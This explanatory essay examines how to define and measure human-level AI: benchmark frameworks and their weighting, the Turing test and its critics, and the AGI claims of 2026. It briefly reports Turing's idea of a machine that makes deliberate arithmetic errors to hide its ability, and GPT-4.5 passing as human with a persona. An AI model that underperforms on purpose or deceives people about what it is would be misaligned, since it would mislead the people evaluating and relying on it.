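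The scale also separates how well a system performs from how many things it can do. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* reports that Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, at the highest level, but only as a narrow system. They rated the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as general systems at the Emerging level, although these might reach Competent on some tasks. The ratings are now out of date, but the distinction is still useful because a calculator and a clumsy but versatile chatbot fall short of people in different ways.

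Comparing a system with skilled adults on every task sets a standard that no person meets when there are many tasks. Hardly anyone is both a good translator and a good plumber, for example. A system that matched the median practitioner of every trade would be far more capable than any person who has ever lived, even though each of its scores would be ordinary for that trade.

### Above the median at everything

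In 2026 Google DeepMind published a successor to the levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which is based on abilities instead of trades. It lists ten: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and suppressing impulses), problem solving and social cognition.

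For each ability, testers would give the system and a large sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks should stay private, so that no system can learn the answers in advance, and an independent party should check the results. The researchers limit the sample to adults with an upper secondary education because many real situations require knowledge that people usually learn at school. The system's result for each ability is the percentage of this sample that it outperforms. The researchers illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and give no results for real ones.

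By this method, a system that is below the median on even one of the ten abilities "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". One that is above the median on all ten can match the abilities of at least half the sample. Few adults would meet this second description, although it sounds like an ordinary adult. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them.

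Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher. Suppose the scores followed bell curves and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5. We could then model a person's scores by drawing eleven random numbers from the same bell curve, one for the person and one for each ability, and subtracting the person's number from each of the other ten. All ten scores are above average only if the person's number is the lowest of the eleven, which happens one time in 11. On that assumption, ten out of eleven people would have what the framework calls significant weaknesses.

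Reaching the median on every ability is therefore a much higher standard than matching the median person. It may still be a good standard for AI, because a system that is weak at one ability may fail at jobs that need that ability. But if a company's system failed this standard, the company could truthfully reply that most of its staff would fail too.

### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a different group of people and list of tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take the tasks from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built this theory from a century of research into which test results rise and fall together, and most of the main IQ tests now follow it.

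The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. One general knowledge question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. In a reasoning question, a shopper picks up a can with mouldy crisps inside, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2025.

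| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories because they didn't keep what they learned between sessions. Newer systems have long since overtaken both, but Hendrycks and colleagues' project website gives scores only for these two.

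Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 points represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every area in the test, rather than anyone with a college education. A full score requires calculus as well as common sense, and many people with degrees would struggle to find the value of *k* for which an integral equals 1. A score of 57 therefore shouldn't be read as 57 percent of a typical person's ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticizes existing benchmarks, citing this framework as an example, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without tests on a good sample of adults, we can't know whether an ordinary graduate would get 95 points or 75.

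A system also earns no extra points for exceeding the human standard. Khoja, who worked on the framework, and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics. It still got only 3 points out of 10 for speed, because it was slow at tasks involving images, sounds or a mouse pointer, or couldn't do them. Reading a thousand times faster than a person earns the same single point as reading at a good human pace. This is reasonable for a test meant to find missing abilities, but the total can't show how valuable a system's strengths are.

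The list of abilities does not include translation, and the sample questions are in English, so a program could go from very bad to excellent at translating into Czech without gaining a point. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, since they want to measure the mind of an educated person rather than the abilities of a whole economy.

Both frameworks list ten abilities, but the lists are quite different. Speed is a tenth of the score in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, while DeepMind's researchers recommend measuring it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Social cognition is one of the ten main abilities in DeepMind's framework, but understanding other people's thoughts is worth 2 points out of 100 in the Hendrycks framework. Mathematics is a separate domain only in the Hendrycks framework.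 Both lists draw on decades of research into human thinking, which evidently leaves a good deal of room for choice about which abilities to include and how much each should count.

### Notebooks and second attempts

Testers also have to decide what help a system may use. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness. For example, a model that can't store memories may reread a long record of its conversations. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a job takes weeks, so counting it as memory would make the system seem more general than it is.

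*A bad definition of AGI*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, questions where this rule stops. The tests of long-term memory don't allow external tools, but GPT-5 could write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The post asks why written reasoning should count as the system's own ability when using external tools counts as a trick.

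*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* takes the opposite approach and tests the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. It admits the awkward consequence that adding a tool makes a system more intelligent, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. The better rule depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher looking for missing abilities has good reason to test without tools. An employer would let a human translator use a dictionary and should presumably let a program use one too.

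The rule for success matters as much as the rule about tools. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple problems, grouped into sets of four close variants. One problem was to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a set, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent.

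Part of that drop is arithmetic. A system with a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent attempts will succeed on all four only 88.5 percent of the time. An occasionally careless person would lose marks the same way, so a fair comparison has to score people by the same rule. Someone who needs one good translation and can check it may care about the first figure, while a hospital that sends out thousands of unchecked letters needs the second.

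### Nine perfect scores and a zero

After choosing the people and the tasks, a tester who wants a single score still has to combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues weight each domain equally to reward breadth, but they say other weights could be reasonable.

The choice of weights can make a large difference to the score of a system as uneven as GPT-5. Suppose knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20 percent of the total, and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40 percent equally. GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 74. If working memory, both kinds of long-term memory and visual processing each counted for 20 percent instead, and the other six domains shared the rest equally, it would fall to 39. Someone could argue for the first set of weights because office work consists mostly of reading, writing and calculation, or for the second because an office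 assistant needs to remember what happened the day before.

Adding up weighted scores also lets high scores make up for low ones, however low. A system with nine scores of 100 and one of 0 has an average of 90. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if the zero were in memory storage, the system would have a kind of amnesia despite its high total, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

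Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes calculating the total differently. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. One way to account for this is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The system with nine perfect scores and one zero then gets 0 instead of 90.

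The ordinary average and the geometric mean belong to the same family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p gets closer to 0. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. With nine scores of 100 and one of 10, the three results are 91, 79 and 53.

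Fourati averages the results for every value of p from −1 to 1, so a system does well only if its scores are both high and even. By this measure GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24. In his calculations GPT-5's ordinary average is 58, a point higher than the published total, and its geometric mean is 16.

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because one of its scores is 0. It comes out at 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. Using a number a million times smaller would lower the mean to about 4. The overall score also depends on the range of p. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45 percent rather than 24.

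Small differences near zero have large effects on these means. If nine of the ten scores are perfect, raising the weakest from 0 to 1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 63, and no memory test is good enough to justify such a jump. Fourati's best evidence for his measure is that it comes close to results on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 got between 10 and 18 percent on one, depending on the version, and GPT-4 got about 6 percent on another. These matches are weak support because a percentage on a puzzle test and a percentage of human ability measure different things, and an easier test would have matched the ordinary average better.

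A more serious difficulty is that a strict version of the measure would put a blind adult's intelligence at zero, because that person would get no points for visual processing. No sensible definition of human level can have this result. Fourati writes that an AI that fails completely in memory or perception can't count as general, and is right that some weaknesses ruin everything else. But others don't, and telling them apart requires knowing what the abilities are for, which a formula that treats all ten alike doesn't take into account.

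### Can abilities form a single line?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this kind of difficulty has no solution. They call the human standard shifting, vague and "arguably unprincipled". It shifts because people tend to revise it when machines reach it. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another. A researcher could divide thinking into types of task, weight them and calculate that a system's intelligence is 3.56, but another could always build an equally plausible model that gives a very different answer.

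Critics who call the human-level standard unprincipled object to the choice of humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes shouldn't be the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, so a list of tasks that people find natural leaves these out. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, similarly calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

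Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and that it varies separately for every kind of goal and environment rather than along a single line. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is better than people at some things and worse at others, and makes mistakes few humans would make. One of their examples is a program that mistakes one object for another after someone changes an image in a way people can't see. They compare this with optical illusions, which fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to a creature immune to them. So we can't infer much about a system's general abilities from one absurd mistake or one high IQ score.

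No single set of weights is correct, but some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Likewise, a system that matched the human standard in every domain would be at human level whatever the weights. Disagreement about weights matters for systems that are above the standard in some domains and below it in others. AI systems so far have been like this, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to remain so for a long time.

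Even if a system must reach the standard in every domain, someone still has to decide how to combine its results on the many tasks within each domain. In the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, calculus counts for twice as much as planning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says testers could calculate an overall score for each ability in many ways, and doesn't choose one.

The objection to using humans as the standard is weaker. It counts against the view that general intelligence is by nature human. But someone who asks whether a program can do a translator's job can reasonably compare it with translators. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Specifying those goals and environments removes much of the vagueness.

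### How often the hard sentences come up

Majumdar (2026) formalizes a similar idea in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that the claim that a system is an AGI is neither true nor false until we specify a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much time, computing power and outside help the system may use. In his view, the term "human-level" doesn't specify these things, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. He adds that people are not general problem solvers, since they are adapted to a narrow range of situations and fail at sums that are trivial for a machine.

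How often each kind of task appears can determine whether a program outperforms a person. Suppose a program scores 90 on translating ordinary letters but only 20 on letters with a trap, such as the sentence about the two nurses and the men's world record. A bilingual neighbour scores 70 on both. If 5 percent of the letters contain a trap, the program's average is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 86.5, well above the neighbour's. If half of them do, its average is 55. The neighbour outscores the program once traps appear in more than about 29 percent of letters, without any change in either one's skill.

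Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as an AGI. If the program in the example has to score at least 70 on 95 percent of its letters, it passes when 4 percent of them contain a trap and fails when 6 percent do.

Any pass mark has this effect on a candidate close to it, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The program's average falls only from 87.2 to 85.8 between the two cases. In general, if scores run from 0 to 100, replacing 2 percent of the tasks can't move the average by more than 2 points. The average is fairly stable even when a small change in the tasks reverses the yes-or-no verdict, which is a good reason to publish the average.

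He also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI in his sense. Testers can still give a particular program a random sample of 1,000 letters and estimate the share it translates acceptably to within about 3 percentage points.

Majumdar makes a good case that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and can't serve as a theoretical definition of AGI. But many practical questions about programs are sociological comparisons. An office deciding whether to use a translation program wants to know how well the program translates the letters the office receives, compared with the people it could hire.

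### A basket of tasks

Governments measure inflation with a conventional standard of this kind. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, give each one a weight and track the total price. Different baskets would give different rates of inflation, and prices may rise faster for a pensioner than for a student. Nobody thinks there is one true basket, but the index is still useful because the statisticians publish its contents and don't change them to suit the result.

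A published standard for human level can be useful in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that a company can't first find out what its system is good at and then call those abilities intelligence. It also points out that the definition fails to specify whether a system may wait for instructions or has to act on its own initiative.

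Fixed standards also let people check forecasts. Khoja and Hiscott don't claim that the framework captures what everyone means by AGI, but people who accept it for the sake of argument can at least disagree about the same thing. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model that scored above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers later reposted the article, he added that newer models had made him more confident. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that the executives who announced AGI in September 2026 named no definition or test, so their claims can't be checked in the same way.

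The comparison with inflation has limits. Statisticians weight prices by what households spend, but nothing comparable supports giving auditory processing and mathematics 10 percent each. Prices are also easy to observe, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade the same system somewhat differently. They also warn that companies sometimes train their systems on questions very similar to those in a test, which raises the score without improving the ability being tested.

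Better weights are often available for a single job. A translation office can count how many contracts, recipes and medical leaflets it receives, and can treat a wrong dose in a leaflet as worse than a clumsy phrase in a recipe. It can then give the same documents to the system and to the translators it would otherwise hire. The result would hold only for that office and that kind of work, but even a system with all 100 points in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues would have to take the office's test, because the framework doesn't include translation.

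## Tests of human-like behaviour and why the criteria change

Anyone who scores a program against people has to choose which people and tasks to use, and how much each task counts. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that seems to make these choices unnecessary. A judge can ask a machine and a person any questions, and then tries to tell which is which.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think but declined to define "think". He wrote that if the word's meaning depended on common usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with the imitation game, in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new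 question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the judge only has to tell a human from a machine.

Typing keeps looks and voices out of the contest. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can be about almost anything, and a machine that is better than people at something has to hide it in order to pass. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds is told 105,621. The right answer is 105,721. Turing didn't remark on the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

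Turing recognised that his imitation game could be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because people are slow and careless at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass as a person even if it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not worry anyone if a machine can play the game well. Passing therefore counts in a machine's favour, although failing does little to show that it cannot think.

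The test also has a comparison group, consisting of the person the machine competes against and the judge who has to tell them apart. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A program that fools an average interrogator may not fool a specialist. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This second prediction was about how people would use the word, although Turing had just refused to let usage settle whether machines can think.

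### Block's look-up machine

Some of Turing's critics said that a machine could produce fine words without thinking. Turing agreed that playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet would be an easy trick, but he doubted that anyone would call it an easy trick if a machine could discuss its sonnet line by line. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with enough recorded replies to hold such a discussion just by playing them back.

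People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Ned Block imagines a team of programmers with unlimited time who pick out all those in which every second remark is a sensible reply, perhaps one that an imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

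Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. In one of his examples, a man plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He seems to play brilliantly until someone notices what he is doing. Block thinks a mind could still be intelligent without working like ours, as Martians would be if they behaved as we do but processed information very differently. He claims only that at least one kind of process doesn't count as intelligent.

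The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build, even more so than Choi's table of stored replies. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means.

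This answer works against a theoretical definition, because one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. It is a much weaker objection to the test as a working rule, because no machine that passes in real life can be looking up every reply. A long, varied conversation is therefore still good evidence that the machine is doing more than that. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects even the theoretical conclusion and argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

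Smaller tricks are a more practical worry. Block describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to let the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible people are.

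If someone only needs one letter translated, it does not matter whether the program looked up the translation or worked it out, as long as it is right. But knowing the process helps predict how the program will handle the next letter. If it uses a table of common phrases, for example, it can be expected to do well on ordinary letters and fail on the first unusual one.

### Seagulls and breakfast cereals

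The psychologist Robert French accepted that a machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he complained that hardly anything except a person could pass. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990), he describes an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight, but moving through the air would include pebbles, staying up would include balloons, and having wings would include penguins. They eventually agree that anything they can't tell from a seagull on a radar screen can fly. Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds.

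French thought judges could expose any machine that had not lived a human life. The judge first asks ordinary people to rate, for example, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, on a scale from 0 to 10. Flugblogs sounds awful and Flugly rather sweet, even though they share a syllable. People can't easily explain these reactions because they come from unconscious associations with other words. The judge then asks the candidates fifty or a hundred such questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the poll. French thought the same method would catch a being just like us but with eyes on its knees, because it would have different associations with bicycles and crowded hallways, though nobody thinks eye position has much to do with intelligence.

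French concluded that the Turing test detects human intelligence as shaped by a particular culture, not intelligence in general. He also objected that its only results are pass and fail. He regarded intelligence as a continuum that runs from spiders through sparrows, dogs and monkeys to adult humans, but a spider and a dog would both fail the test.

Ten years later French (2000) still held that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human could pass. This forecast has not held up well, because people leave traces of their associations in what they write. Statistics from a search engine covering about 350 million web pages were enough to produce suitable answers to a sample of French's own questions, though the search engine had no human experience. But French's distinction doesn't depend on his forecast. Even if a program can learn human associations from text, a judge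 who looks for them is still testing for something human, and a highly intelligent machine without them would fail.

### What GPT-4.5 did with a persona

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that a program had passed the Turing test. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes said which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates at the university and others paid volunteers recruited online. A separate experiment allowed 15 minutes. The researchers tested the two strongest models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, with and without a "persona" prompt, which told them to play a certain kind of person with a certain writing style.

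| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would pick each as the human about half the time. They picked LLaMa 56 percent of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from half. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, so they must have noticed a difference between it and the real people and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They were right in only 27 percent of games with GPT-4.5, far below the 70 percent that Turing had forecast as a ceiling.

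The experiment shows that a program from early 2025, with suitable instructions, could pass for human with ordinary judges in a short conversation. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was as intelligent as the people it beat. Its score doubled when it was given a persona, although the persona didn't make it more intelligent. Bergen said the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, a far more capable program that the researchers used as a baseline.

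Still, the result shows considerable skill with language, because the models had to keep up a character through minutes of unpredictable questions. A persona would not have helped ELIZA, which can't follow instructions. Bergen noted that the models could appear human once someone had told them how, but were less good at working out for themselves what it would take.

The undergraduates were slightly better judges than the online volunteers, possibly because they could ask about their shared life on campus. French would have expected this. The judge he had in mind, who brings poll results and a hundred prepared questions, would be much harder to fool than a student with five minutes.

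### Chess after Deep Blue

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news. Similarly, people treated chess as a stand-in for thinking for decades, but it lost much of its importance in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The article quotes a friend of its writer who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called the AI systems of 2025 humanlike or better if they could have seen them.

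The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine acquires an ability that seemed uniquely human, people downgrade that ability to something merely mechanical so that humans remain special. Turing had already described this motive, writing that we like to believe we are superior to the rest of creation, and that the feeling is probably strongest in intellectual people because they value thinking most. He also noticed that describing the method a machine could use rarely impresses anyone, because people find the method "really rather base". Every ability has some method behind it, so someone who dismisses each ability once they understand it will never judge a machine intelligent.

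But people may also revise a criterion because they have learned something. When the only good chess players were people with a normal range of other abilities, it was reasonable to guess that a machine would need a similar range to beat a champion. Deep Blue beat one without it. Doctors stop relying on a blood test if it keeps giving positive results in healthy people, but they don't change their definition of the disease. In the same way, people can stop treating chess as a sign of intelligence without changing what they mean by intelligence.

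These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are learning, they should drop a criterion when a machine meets it but turns out to lack the other abilities, and they should stop dropping criteria once machines have those abilities too. If they are protecting a privilege, they should find a new requirement whatever machines can do. Chess fits the first prediction well, because Deep Blue could do nothing else. The first explanation is also consistent with people still admiring a human champion's mind, since the champion has the other abilities.

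Nobody can dismiss a program that converses, writes software and solves hard mathematical problems as good at only one thing. Anyone who adds a further requirement for such programs should be able to explain what meeting it would show. Turing listed things that people of his day said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. Learning from experience is useful for almost every job, but he thought that building a machine to enjoy strawberries would be idiotic.

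Turing explained such lists differently. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines must be like that. They were also learning, but from a misleading sample. Both explanations can be true of the same person, so the motive is hard to establish. The new criterion is easier to judge. It is less suspect if the critic states it before any machine meets it and if ordinary people can meet it.

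### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 four academics at UC San Diego argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that machines had already met any reasonable criterion and that the evidence was clear. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing-test experiment) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

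They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the article at length, reports that they accept there is no sharp boundary and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They then reject several requirements they consider unfair. A system needn't be perfect or know every subject, because no person meets either standard. It also needn't work like a brain or surpass humans.

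Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, in order of increasing difficulty, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle level includes gold-medal results in olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues found that the best language models of the time had reached the first two levels. They add that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

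That last point is true, but it isn't necessarily a double standard. When two abilities go together in people, a program may still have one without the other, so it is reasonable to ask a program for more evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related argument in the comments on Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, we would reasonably want more evidence than a glance.

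Maudlin also appeals to look-up tables to show that behaviour can't define intelligence. People used to answer that such a table would have to be larger than the universe. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, and thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. But his claim about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he and the four academics disagree about.

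Several of the objections concern particular things that people have and language models lack. Chen and colleagues had anticipated most of them, and the commenters were not satisfied:

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Reply in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no body. | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. | Daniel Story: their definition refers to human tasks, and some of those involve movement. |
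| Models do not set their own goals. | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question can be intelligent. | Will Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and they hardly argue against this. |
| Models make things up. | People have false memories and biases. | Elisa Freschi: models make kinds of mistakes that people don't. |
| Models need enormous amounts of data. | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. | Freschi: children recognise patterns from very little, while models depend on sheer quantity. |

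The answer about chess masters is right if we only want to know how well someone plays today. But in a job that keeps changing, how fast someone learns is one of the abilities that count. Story's objection raises a different problem, because Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, yet base their own definition of general intelligence on what humans can do. They could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that don't need a body, but that would make it clearer that they had chosen the list of tasks.

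In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box, so we should not compare people and language models by their outputs as if both were. People built the models, and we know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, this already explains their behaviour without adding intelligence to the explanation. To establish general intelligence, we would need behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

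This standard seems impossible to meet. Every program has some mechanism that produces its behaviour, so a machine could count as intelligent only until its makers understood it. It is also doubtful that we know the mechanism in the relevant sense. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text does little to explain how it got its abilities, just as knowing that natural selection favours survival does little to explain how people do algebra. Block's machine is different because we can trace each of its replies to the programmer who wrote it.

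*Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post, makes a simpler objection to the question of whether the models have human-level intelligence. It calls such intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right. Chen and colleagues make a good case that the models have broad abilities, and that anyone who denies them general intelligence for being imperfect would have to deny it to people too. Their evidence for "human-level" is weaker, because the standard shifts between an adequate conversationalist and an olympiad winner.

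### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

By September 2026 company executives were making the same claim with less argument. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. StudioMeyer, a company blog, reported that when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it "a much more gray, fuzzy thing".

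Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot (2026), and in the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents. In the September post he also promised 400,000 more of the chips used to train and run AI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia sells these chips, so his opinion is weak evidence. On the same day, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

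Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises such claims, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester agrees with this criticism of Huang but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI, but now turned to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus had at least named the tasks before Astra existed, but failing them doesn't show that a program is below human level if most people couldn't do them either.

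Companies have a reason to move the criteria the other way. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after every advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase it. Researchers who knew the term AGI before it became popular also disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint seems to be that Astra isn't superhuman, which is no reason to deny that it has reached human level.

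The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, assessed Astra against tests proposed over the years. These included Turing's game, a test of whether machines can do paid jobs, and the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. For Turing's game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on several of the others. OpenAI's own figures for Astra ranged from 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of automated work. Without human scores on the same tasks, these percentages can't show whether Astra did better or worse than people.

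The society also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A correct solution would belong at the highest of Chen and colleagues' three levels. But according to OpenAI, an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it.

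One test, ARC-AGI-3, did include people. A player enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the goal, how things behave and what to do. Astra scored 62.7 percent when ARC Prize, which runs the test, used its standard software, designed to treat every company's models alike. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept Astra's reasoning from one request to the next.

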